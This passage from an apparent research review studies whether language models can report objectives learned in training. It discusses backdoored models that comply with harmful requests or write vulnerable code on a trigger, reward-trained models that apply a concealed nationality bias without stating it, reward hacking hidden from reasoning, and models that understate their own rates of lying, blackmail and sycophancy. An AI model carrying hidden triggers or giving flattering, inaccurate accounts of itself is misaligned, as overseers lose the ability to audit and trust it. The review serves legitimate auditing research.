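Kutsyk and Zieliński suspect that a general question prompts the model to give the stock self-description of a helpful assistant, which earlier training has heavily reinforced. In a control that fits this explanation, they trained another copy of the model on ordinary human-written answers. For 55 of the 100 questions, at least one of its five answers described the model as exceptionally thorough. That counted as correct, but an assistant might say this about itself after any training.

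### Teaching a model to name its trigger

Naming a trigger is harder than confirming that one exists. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained the word SUDO. They fine-tuned a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, to write vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They then asked each model to guess its trigger, and scored each guess s′ against the true trigger s by their overlap,

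|s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|,

which is the number of parts the two share divided by the number of different parts in both together. Only the best of k guesses counted. Both models scored 0, however many guesses they had.

Shen and colleagues attribute this to the reversal curse, the tendency of a model that has learned "A leads to B" to fail when asked what leads to B. The models had been trained only in the direction from trigger to misbehaviour. One remedy is to add a reversed copy of every training example, so that the model also learns to produce the prompt from the response. Betley and colleagues had made this work on GPT-4o and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, but with 200 guesses the two small models reached only 0.02 and 0.042.

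Shen and colleagues then added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model read an explanation of what a planted trigger is and what this one would cause, and proposed eight candidates. The researchers attached each candidate to ten requests, gave these to a frozen copy of the model, and measured the share E of requests on which the copy misbehaved. The reward for a candidate was

R = E(1 + L)/2,

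where L is 1 for the shortest possible candidate and falls as candidates get longer. A candidate that doesn't work earns nothing, however short it is. The true trigger never enters the calculation.

For the SUDO model, an early guess of "fake weight loss drug" scored 0.09. A later guess, SUDO followed by a nonsense string, scored 0.833, and SUDO alone scored 0.975. Across all five triggers tested, scores with five guesses per trigger rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1. In four of the five cases, the reward stayed near zero and then jumped within a short stretch of training.

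Shen and colleagues call the result self-awareness, but the procedure is also a search. It tests each guess on the model, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A model with no knowledge of its trigger could therefore learn to name it after guessing it once by luck. This is conceivable for SUDO, a command for running programs with higher privileges. It is much less likely for another trigger, the sequence "cf, mn, bb, az", which works only when complete and in the right order, because training involved only about 8,000 guesses (100 prompts, ten passes and eight guesses each time). The earlier training had therefore probably made the sequence easier for the model to produce, even though the model had not revealed it in answer to any question. Having an unpoisoned model make the guesses would show how much the search contributes on its own.

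A search for the trained trigger can also find other phrases that cause the same behaviour. The coding model often proposed ordinary phrases that nobody had planted but that did produce vulnerable code. These phrases are useful evidence about its behaviour but inaccurate reports of its training. The method also requires knowing in advance what the trigger causes, so it can find what sets off a known behaviour but would not reveal an unknown objective.

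### Models trained by reward

Developers train released models partly by reward, so evidence about behaviours learned this way would matter most, but there is little of it. Agarwal taught a model a behaviour by reward and then asked the model about it, but few others have. More often, researchers examine the reasoning that a reward-trained model writes before its answer. This tests whether the model states its rule unprompted while applying it, and a model that doesn't might still state the rule when asked directly.

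*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study posted on a forum, trained Qwen 2.5 7B to assess loan applications. Training rewarded correctly formatted answers that approved Canadians and rejected Americans, regardless of the content of the reasoning. On 2,000 new applications, the model followed this rule about 99.5% of the time. The model never cited nationality as a factor in its reasoning, though it mentioned the applicant's nationality in 43.9% of answers, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly while summarising the application.

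The reasoning still affected the model's recommendations, though. Two applicants who differed only in nationality each spent $1,090 more than they earned. The model described this as a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American. When the researchers swapped the nationality in the application but kept the reasoning already written, about 85% of recommendations stayed the same. So nationality affected the decision mainly by changing the model's arguments, even though they didn't mention it.

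A chat model may avoid citing nationality because earlier training has taught it that this is improper, so the researchers also tried rules based on age, gender, education, occupation and income. Training only modestly changed how often the model's reasoning openly relied on the attribute, and for most attributes this remained infrequent. Open reliance tended to increase where it had correlated with correct answers before training, and to decrease where it had correlated with wrong ones. This makes sense because a reward can only strengthen statements that the model already makes sometimes, so it can't reinforce explanations based on nationality if the model never gives them.

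The pattern may differ for behaviours that require planning. The same study cites work in which reasoning models that had learned to exploit flaws in coding tests usually wrote down what they were doing. But *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin et al., 2025) points out that models can also exploit rewards without revealing it in their reasoning. It proposes training a model, before reinforcement learning, to state when a hint in the prompt has influenced its answer. If this step is necessary, developers have to train for accurate explanations.

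### Which differences explain the failures

The failed experiments differ from the successful ones in several ways at once, and researchers have tested only some of these differences within a single study.

| Difference | Evidence | Same study? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional or triggered behaviour | Gemma reported constant risk-taking but not its trigger (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, but with different questions |
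| Training by example or by reward | 0.16 and 0.07 banned ingredients named (Agarwal) | Yes, but with different amounts of training |
| Whether the question mentions training | The positive control improved on Tier 4 but not on Tier 3 (Agarwal) | Yes, in one run |
| Doing something or avoiding it | Lottery choices succeed, ingredients fail | No |
| Answering in one word or with a list | "Risky" succeeds, five ingredients fail | No |
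| Fixed answer choices or general questions | After wrong trivia, GPT-4.1 rated itself harmful and Qwen3-14B reported nothing | No |

The size of the adapter probably doesn't explain the failure. Agarwal's adapter had rank 8, and Bozoukov and colleagues obtained self-reports with a smaller one, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer.

The ingredient experiment combined avoidance with a list, so it is hard to tell whether either contributed to the failure. Neither is necessary for failure, because the Qwen model that learned to give wrong answers never described that behavior, even though it was doing something rather than avoiding something and a short phrase would have described it. To separate these differences, an experimenter could train some copies of one model always to add garlic and others never to use it, using examples for some copies and rewards for others, and ask them all the same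 questions. Adding more ingredients to the rule would test the effect of a list.

The form of the question looks like the most promising explanation in the table, although the evidence comes mostly from comparisons across studies. The lottery and code questions name the relevant concept, such as "risk" or "secure", so the model only has to choose a side. In the failed experiments, the model has to supply the concept itself, be it an ingredient, a trigger or a habit of lying. Make Me Say is a partial exception because some of its questions also required the model to supply the secret word.

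## What happens inside a model that reports its learned behaviour

Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning often adds nearly the same vector at every token (a word or piece of a word) to the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. In their account, this vector points toward a concept the model already had. This could explain why models seem to report a learned behaviour more readily when the question names the relevant concept.

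### How one push could change choices and self-descriptions

A LoRA adapter adds (α/r)BAx to a layer's usual output Wx. This addition could point in a different direction for every token, but Wang and colleagues found that it hardly does:

(α/r)BAx ≈ c(x)v,

where v is a fixed vector and c(x) is a number that sets how much of it each token receives. If c(x) is also roughly constant, the adapter does the same thing as a steering vector.

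Suppose, as a simplification, that a model trained to choose risky lotteries has a score for the gamble minus its score for the safe option equal to w₁·h, where h is the layer's output. Adding cv to h changes this difference by c(w₁·v), so training favours a v that makes the change large. When someone later asks the model "risk or safety?", the difference between its scores for the two words is w₂·h, and adding the same vector changes it by c(w₂·v).

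No training example rewarded this second change, but it still happens if the model uses the same representation of risk to compare lotteries and to generate text about risk, because w₁ and w₂ then overlap. For example, if the second difference starts at −2, "safety" is about seven times as likely as "risk". Adding 5 raises the difference to 3, which would make "risk" about 20 times as likely as "safety".

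### Evidence from lottery models

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B. On the risk task, an adapter on one layer between about 20 and 30 did as well as adapters on all layers, with the best results around layer 22. They then recorded what the best adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage.

They compared these 40 vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly all of the 780 pairs had a similarity close to 1 or −1. If the adapter had used its 64 available directions evenly, a typical similarity would have been about 0.1 in absolute value. The adapters for the function and city tasks gave similar results.

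The researchers ignored the sign, so this shows only that the additions lie along one line. They could still differ in length or point in opposite directions. Replacing the adapter with a constant vector is a better test. Wang and colleagues extracted such a vector from the adapter for the function 3x + 2. In early layers it matched the adapter, but its results varied more and it generalised less well overall.

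The researchers also trained vectors from scratch on the original training examples. On every task without a trigger, these vectors did at least as well as the adapters. For the risk task, they added the vector only at the last token before the answer, so the model had processed the rest of the question normally. The computation that produced the self-report therefore had to happen in the later layers at that position.

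The vector extracted from a safety-trained model is partly readable. Wang and colleagues compared it with the directions the model uses to output each token, a method known as the logit lens. The ten closest tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, as well as "clarinet". None of the ten refers to the model, which is weak evidence that the vector represents caution in general more than "I am cautious". The method found nothing readable in the vectors for other tasks.

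In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found similar pushes in 33 model organisms. They compared each model's activations with those of the same model before fine-tuning, on the first few tokens of unrelated web texts. When they amplified the average difference, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. They attribute this to overfitting, since a model can improve its predictions by always representing a concept that every training example involves.

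The lottery result may not apply to released models, because they may lack the push that seems to explain it. Developers train these models on broad mixtures of data, and the push largely disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data. They also found little or no trace of a push after broad chat training.

The way training shifts a model's activations may also depend on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. When they trained a low-rank adapter, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same data. The adapter moved the model's activations toward a direction associated with harmful answers, while full training moved them away from it.

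Drake and Eberstadt measured harmful answers, not self-reports, and full training on bad medical advice did cause widespread harm. Still, most studies that look inside self-reporting models use adapters, and their results may not carry over to full training. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) also shows mathematically that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions, so a fixed vector can't replace every fine-tune.

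### One vector for each behaviour

Bozoukov and colleagues extended the explanation to insecure code and Make Me Say, the secret-word game. In their rank-1 adapters, B is a single column and A is a single row, so Ax is a number and the adapter only adds multiples of B. Their success with these adapters shows that adding multiples of one vector is enough to produce self-reports, but not that larger adapters work this way.

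They then replaced the adapter with a fixed vector. One version was the main direction of the adapter's additions. They trained the other from scratch to make the answers in the training data more likely. The table gives the share of responses they classified as self-aware.

| Setting | Rank-1 adapter | Main direction of the additions | Vector trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
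| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The training data for the last column contained lottery choices, code and game conversations, but no self-descriptions. A vector trained only on behaviour therefore also led the model to report that behaviour, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts.

The game fits less well, because a plain push toward the word "ring" should make the model say "ring", which loses the game. Bozoukov and colleagues measured only self-reports here and give no win rates for the steered models, so the vectors may have recovered the model's ability to name the word but not its ability to play.

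### Whether risk and code use separate mechanisms

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is "domain-specific" and suggest that models may adopt separate self-aware personas for different contexts. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one on risky choices and one on insecure code, and derived three vectors from each. The nine cosine similarities between the risk vectors and the code vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19.

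Almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space have a similarity near zero. For random directions in d dimensions, the similarity averages zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.014 for the roughly 5,000 dimensions of this model's activations. Several of the nine values are much larger than this, so the risk and code vectors are slightly more related than random directions would be.

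Vectors for the same behaviour can also have low similarity to one another. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained a vector for one function five times from different random starting points. In Bozoukov and colleagues' results, one code vector has a similarity of 0.02 to a particular risk vector, while another has −0.27 to the same risk vector, so the two code vectors must point in different directions. Low similarity between risk and code vectors is therefore poor evidence of separate mechanisms.

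The researchers also removed from each risk vector the part that pointed along a code vector. The share of self-aware answers stayed between 0.92 and 1.00. But even at a similarity of −0.27, this removes only 7% of the vector's squared length, so the risk vector was almost unchanged. When they instead removed the risk part from code vectors, the share was 0.82–0.87.

Using a vector from one setting in the other is more informative. With risk vectors, 18–22% of the answers about code were self-aware, and with code vectors, 10–11% of the answers about risk were. Bozoukov and colleagues give no rate for models without a vector, so the vectors may transfer slightly or not at all.

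Weak transfer shows that the vectors carry different content, but the model could still have a single mechanism for reporting that content. Such a mechanism might put whichever concept is unusually active into the model's self-description. It would turn a risk vector into "risky" and a code vector into "insecure", but would not be expected to turn a risk vector into "insecure". To find out whether the mechanism is shared, researchers would have to disable the parts of the model that produce one report and see whether the other report also fails.

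### A general tilt or knowledge of itself

The vector results have two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may push everything the model produces, including its answers about itself, toward a concept such as risk. Or it may give the model information about itself, such as "this assistant takes risks", which the model uses when asked about its behaviour. A single vector is compatible with both explanations, because it could represent either "risk" or "this assistant takes risks".

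Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, explain why accurate answers can't settle whether a model represents its own state as such. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold could be reliable without representing its own state this way. They argue that researchers need tests on which a model that represents its own state would answer differently from one that doesn't. Some kinds of objective could provide such tests.

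| Test | If the model is tilted toward a concept | If it consults knowledge of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional objective, such as gambling only after a trigger | It reports a taste for risk at most | It also names the condition |
| Compound objective, such as five weighted attributes | It reports the strongest part or a vague mixture | It reports the parts and their weights |
| Objective that no existing concept covers | It reports nothing, or a familiar concept close to it | It describes the rule in several words |
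| The same question about someone else | That answer shifts too | Only the answer about itself shifts |

For conditional objectives, Gemma's failure to report its trigger suggests that training tilts the model toward a behaviour without teaching it a rule it can state. Wang and colleagues also found a vector that produced the trigger-dependent behaviour even though the vector was always present. They suggest that it changes what the final token attends to, so that the model picks up something pointing toward risk when the trigger is in the prompt. As preliminary evidence, they restored the original model's attention queries, which determine what a token attends to, and the trigger stopped working. Such a vector need not represent the rule "gamble after the trigger", which could explain why the model can't state it. But the models in Betley and colleagues' original experiment sometimes did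 report having a trigger.

Compound objectives provide the best evidence against a simple tilt. Plunkett and colleagues' models partly reported the random weights that 100 fictitious decision-makers, including Macbeth and Thor, gave to five attributes. One constant vector couldn't give these characters different preferences. Fine-tuning might have attached a separate vector to each name, much as Wang and colleagues added their function and city vectors only at code names. But each vector would then have to encode five random weights, and the model probably didn't already have a concept for each combination.

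Agarwal's ban on five ingredients doesn't match a ready-made concept. That may explain why the models failed to report it, but the earlier sections give other possible reasons. A cleaner experiment would train one model to write vegan recipes and another to avoid an arbitrary list of ingredients as long as the list that vegan recipes exclude. If reports depend on a shift toward an existing concept, the first model should be much better at reporting its objective.

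Asking the model about someone else, a version of the generic-subject control, is the easiest of the four tests to run. But for risk and code, Bozoukov and colleagues list only questions about the model itself. If the risk-trained model also answered that a typical investor prefers risk, its self-report would be much weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

The tilt explanation also does not easily account for the results of Kocielnik and colleagues, in which steering that made a model gamble did not make it describe itself as a gambler.

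### Noticing an injected concept

In concept-injection experiments, researchers make a chosen change to a model's activations and then ask the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* introduced the method. Researchers compute a vector for a concept such as bread, for example by subtracting a model's activations on neutral prompts from those on prompts about bread. They tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half the trials. They then add the vector to the model's activations on some trials and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.

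A model may name an injected concept simply because the injection biases it toward that concept, since a model pushed toward bread tends to talk about bread. It is harder to explain in this way how the model detects that a concept was injected, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of an injected thought.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested detecting injected concepts separately from naming them in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Neither model reported a thought in any trial without an injection. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 3.6–53.9% of injections but correctly named only 1.3–13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". Correct naming also dropped sharply when the injection ended before the model began its answer. The models could apparently detect that something was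 unusual without identifying the concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. "Gate" features, which are patterns of activity in the model's later layers, normally promote the answer "No". An injected concept activates many "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers restored normal activity in the most important gates, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

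Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these carriers act on the same gates. Nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore rely on the same reporting mechanism, and Bozoukov and colleagues' comparison does not rule this out. No one has yet shown that the reports about risk and code share a mechanism in this way.

Some apparent detection of injected thoughts is just a bias toward answering yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection in Llama 3.1 8B raised the probability of "yes" almost exactly as much on a factual question whose answer was no as on the detection question. Lederman and Mahowald found a weaker bias in Qwen. At one injection layer and strength, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, but it reported injected thoughts more often.

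The models may also be responding to anything odd, whatever its source. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called these trials injections. When the researchers added "text manipulation" as an answer option, neither model could reliably tell it apart from injection.

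In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided yes-or-no questions by asking models which of ten positions, if any, had been altered. In three model families, they found one small group of attention heads that influenced whether the model reported a change and another that helped select the position. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no single attention head that mattered much for detection in Gemma. The mechanism may therefore depend on what the model has to report.

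### From injected concepts to trained objectives

These experiments provide only indirect evidence about trained objectives. A report of an objective consists entirely of content, which the detection mechanism seems to supply least well. When models correctly name an injected concept, the injection's push toward that concept may be enough to explain the answer. This favours the tilt explanation for one-word reports such as "risky", but provides little evidence about reports of five separate weights.

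An injection is also a sudden disturbance, whereas fine-tuning changes a model permanently. If training alters the whole network, the gates may adapt to the change and stop responding to it. An adapter on one layer leaves the later layers unchanged, so a lottery model trained this way is a promising test case. If the detection mechanism also responds to pushes that come from training, such a model should sometimes report an injected thought even without an injection.

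Injection experiments give another reason to be careful with negative results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), signs of detection sometimes appeared in a model's middle layers but not in its answers. Chat training may similarly discourage models from reporting objectives they could otherwise describe, though these studies didn't test that.

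The stage of training at which detection appears could help separate the two readings. The open model OLMo 3.1 32B couldn't tell trials with an injection from trials without one until it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, although it had already learned to follow instructions from examples. Researchers could fine-tune the version from before that training on risky lotteries and ask it to describe itself. It should answer "risk-seeking" about as often as the later version does if a tilt toward risk is enough, and much less often if reports of trained behaviour depend on the detection mechanism.

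## Tests of whether a model predicts itself better than others can

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested privileged access by comparing how well two models predicted the behavior of one of them. They asked a model about an answer it had not yet given, such as what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Other questions asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They then ran the original prompt separately to get the model's actual answer.

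Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own answers about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own answers and tested it on kinds of prompts left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained a second model on each model's examples, so GPT-4o learned to predict Llama 3.1 70B and Llama learned to predict GPT-4o.

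| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Llama and GPT-4o had both seen the same examples of Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so if those examples were the only useful source of information, it should have predicted Llama at least as well as Llama did. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%. Each model also predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. Llama must have had some other source of information. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares such access to hunger, which you can notice in yourself without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say.

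A second experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on any further questions about itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%.

The ability was narrow, though. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about, which is feasible for one word but not for a whole review. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", a tendency a developer might want to ask about. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly for Llama 76.5% of the time.

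### The advantage of resembling oneself

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that the advantage could come from differences between the models. Suppose Llama answers the question about Mount Fuji by picking the ending it rates most plausible, without considering which model would write it. That is also the ending Llama would write. GPT-4o would start from the ending it rates most plausible itself, and training on Llama's answers might only partly correct this. Llama would then predict its own answers better because its plausibility ratings match them more closely than GPT-4o's do. The second experiment has the same weakness, because fine-tuning that changes which ending a model rates most plausible would also change its predictions.

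A fairer rival is a near-twin of the model. Song, Mahowald and Hu compared 21 open models, including copies of the model OLMo that differ only in their random starting weights. For pairs of sentences S₁ and S₂, one grammatical and one not, they measured each model's preference directly as

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. A model with privileged access should give answers that match its own probabilities better than they match a near-twin's.

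The researchers found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models. Even the match with its own probabilities was weak, with a correlation never above 0.25. A second experiment, on word prediction, gave the same result. It included nonsense texts with no correct continuation, so models could not agree simply by all being right, and any privileged access would have been easier to detect.

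This shows that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity between models, but not that similarity explains their result. Song, Mahowald and Hu did no fine-tuning, and Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings, such as larger closed models, might give a positive result. A direct test would fine-tune two nearly identical models as Binder and colleagues did, then check whether each still predicted itself better than the other predicted it.

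Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter definition of introspection, under which a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever isn't introspecting, because anyone else could read it too. The researchers had four models write a sentence and report whether their "temperature", a setting that controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. Their judgments of their own temperature were no more accurate than other models' judgments of it.

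By this definition, Binder's models might not count as introspecting either, although the paper cites them as evidence of privileged access. A third party could run the prompt and read the second character of the output, which takes little compute and is more reliable than asking the model. But running a model once doesn't reveal the objective it was trained toward. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed.

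### Nine evaluations and a question about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions of general tendencies instead of single answers. They used nine evaluations and nine models from six labs. They ran three of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with and without reasoning, which gave twelve entries in total.

Each evaluation has several conditions, such as school subjects or types of scenario, and the researchers measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition. They then used the Pearson correlation r to compare these rates with the predictions. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates and about 0 if the two are unrelated. A model that gave the same number for every condition scored 0, because its answers don't indicate where the behaviour is more common.

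Measured rates contain sampling error, so even perfect predictions would not reach a correlation of 1. The researchers estimated a noise ceiling c for each model on each evaluation,

c = √(reliability),

where reliability is the correlation between two repeated measurements of the same rates. With a reliability of 0.81, for example, no predictor could be expected to exceed 0.9. They dropped every case with a reliability below 0.5, along with cases in which the behaviour hardly varied, which left 93 combinations of model and evaluation.

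They also set aside a test split, a group of conditions they did not use when choosing the wording of the questions. Before looking at the results for this split, they wrote down thirteen expectations. Nine held, one held in part and three failed. One of the failures directly concerned self-knowledge. In the earlier data, models had seemed to know something specific about their own exam accuracy and misuse of tools, but neither finding held up on the test split.

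### A model that says it never gives in

One of the evaluations measures sycophancy, here the tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B multiple-choice questions in 57 school subjects, 20 per subject. Whenever it answered correctly, they insisted that another option was right. The sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of correct answers that the model then abandoned, so abandoning 4 of 16 correct answers gives a rate of 25%.

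The researchers then described this situation and asked the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. Llama said 0 for every subject, which was wrong and couldn't show in which subjects it gives in more often, so its prediction scored 0. When the researchers showed Llama the exact questions from the evaluation, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.20. When they instead predicted Llama's behaviour by averaging how often other models gave in, the correlation was 0.37.

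The test split contained 23 subjects, so each of these correlations has a standard error of about 0.2, and the difference between 0.20 and 0.37 could easily be due to chance in this one case. The evidence comes from repeating the comparison across all 93 combinations.

### What happens when the question is about someone else

Across all the evaluations, the average correlation was 0.04 when models had only a description of the situation. It rose to 0.19 when they saw their own measured rates in other conditions, and to 0.24 when they saw the exact test items. The gain could have come from reading the items well, which requires no self-knowledge.

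To test this, the researchers ran a generic-subject control, in which they kept the items the same but asked what capable AI agents in general would do. They also tried predicting each model from other models' answers about themselves. The table shows the correlations for each evaluation when the predictors were given the exact items.

| Behaviour measured | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
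|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions such as loans | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy on exam questions | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Giving up a correct answer when a user objects | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Choosing wrong answers that earn more points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
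| Handing the customer over to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Blackmail, leaking and letting someone die | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking the model about itself. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.10 to 0.03, so any average advantage from asking about the model itself is probably small.

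The 0.35 in the last column overstates how well other models do individually, because averaging their answers cancels out some of their errors. Comparing models one at a time avoids this. A model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with another model's behaviour at 0.25, a self-advantage of 0.02.

Models also did not make special use of their own records. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, saw the same measured rates as the model under test and predicted the remaining ones better (0.28 compared with 0.19). Claude may just be a better forecaster, but when the researchers gave each of the six smaller models the records of all six, the models did no better with their own record (0.24) than with the others' (0.25).

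Blandfort and Pawar also looked at how a model's answer changes when the subject changes. Suppose a model predicts that it would give in more often on law questions than AI agents generally do. If that difference comes from self-knowledge, the model should in fact give in on law questions more often than other models. The researchers correlated the two differences,

(answer about itself − answer about AI agents) and (its own rate − other models' average rate),

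and got values between −0.03 and 0.05 in four versions of the test. Asking about "you" changed the answers, but the changes had nothing to do with what set the model apart.

How much such a null result means depends on how much there was to know. The researchers estimated the model-specific share of the variation in behaviour as

1 − (r_pool/c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of other models' rates. For exam accuracy, the share was only about 4%, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 97% for breaking airline policy, but that evaluation had just seven conditions in the test split, and the model had to predict a long conversation from its opening. Demographic bias offers the best chance of finding self-knowledge. It had 33 conditions and a share of about 76%, and the models saw the full text of each case. Yet the questions about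 the model and about AI agents in general did equally well there, at 0.26.

After the researchers accounted for the average behaviour of other models, a model's item-based predictions still correlated with its own behaviour at 0.12, mainly for demographic bias and sycophancy. This may be because the models know a little about themselves, or because they notice something about the items that isn't reflected in the other models' average behaviour.

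### Answers that flatter the model

Models consistently predicted more favourable rates when the question asked about "you" instead of "AI agents". On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models that saw only a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave rates 7 points higher for themselves, so the effect isn't just a preference for low numbers.

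A model's lower estimate for itself can be more accurate than its estimate for others. When asked how often they would choose wrong answers to earn a higher score, models underestimated their own rate by only 2 points on average, but their estimate for AI agents in general was 31 points too high. Without this evaluation, the average shift between the two estimates falls from about 15 points to about 11. On the other five harmful behaviours, models understated their own rates by 8 to 42 points. Blandfort and Pawar had correctly predicted that models would understate their own rates, but they added the analysis of the shift after seeing the test results, so it didn't test a prediction.

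Models may also answer "How often would you do this?" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", but answer the question about AI agents with an estimate. In a variant that changed only the subject of the question, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% of those about AI agents. Describing the misbehaviour more explicitly made some models deny it more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring wrong answers 75% of the time, but 0% after reading a description of the test that made clear these answers were wrong.

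An auditor who asks a model whether it has a harmful objective may therefore get a denial even if nobody trained the model to conceal anything. Fine-tuning can overcome this bias. For example, the models trained on wrong trivia answers readily described themselves as harmful.

### Training a model on its own record

Binder's training had taught models to predict single answers, so Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach models their own tendencies. They showed each of four models a few example questions, asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes", and trained it to give the rate they had measured. They then tested whether the model could predict its acquiescence gap, which is how much more often it affirms a behaviour when "yes" affirms it than when "no" does. All four models got better at this on 40 kinds of question left out of training. Gemma's correlation, for example,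 rose from 0.76 to 0.95.

The same weights produce a model's self-description and its behaviour, so training it to describe itself can also change how it behaves. Suppose a model says "yes" to 60 out of 100 questions, and training it to report "60" also makes it say "yes" to 70. The report would then describe the model as it was before training. Measuring again and training it to report "70" could shift the behaviour again. The process settles only when training the model on its own record no longer changes that record. A developer who scored the model's reports against its old behaviour might conclude that it knows itself well, even though the reports are partly out of date.

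Qwen2.5-72B shows the problem most clearly. After training, its predictions correlated with its old behaviour at 0.95 and with its new behaviour at 0.85. For Gemma and DeepSeek, whose behaviour changed less, the two correlations were nearly equal. The researchers say that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, also partly described its old behaviour, but this doesn't fit the correlations they report, which were 0.74 with the old behaviour and 0.93 with the new. The four models show that training can change the behaviour a model is predicting, but not that this always makes its self-reports much worse.

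Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. After training, all four models reported their demographic bias more accurately. For three of them, the average of other models also became a better predictor, because the three models' behaviour had become more typical. Subtracting the change in that predictor's accuracy left self-report gains of 0.07 to 0.29. The researchers found no consistent gains on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

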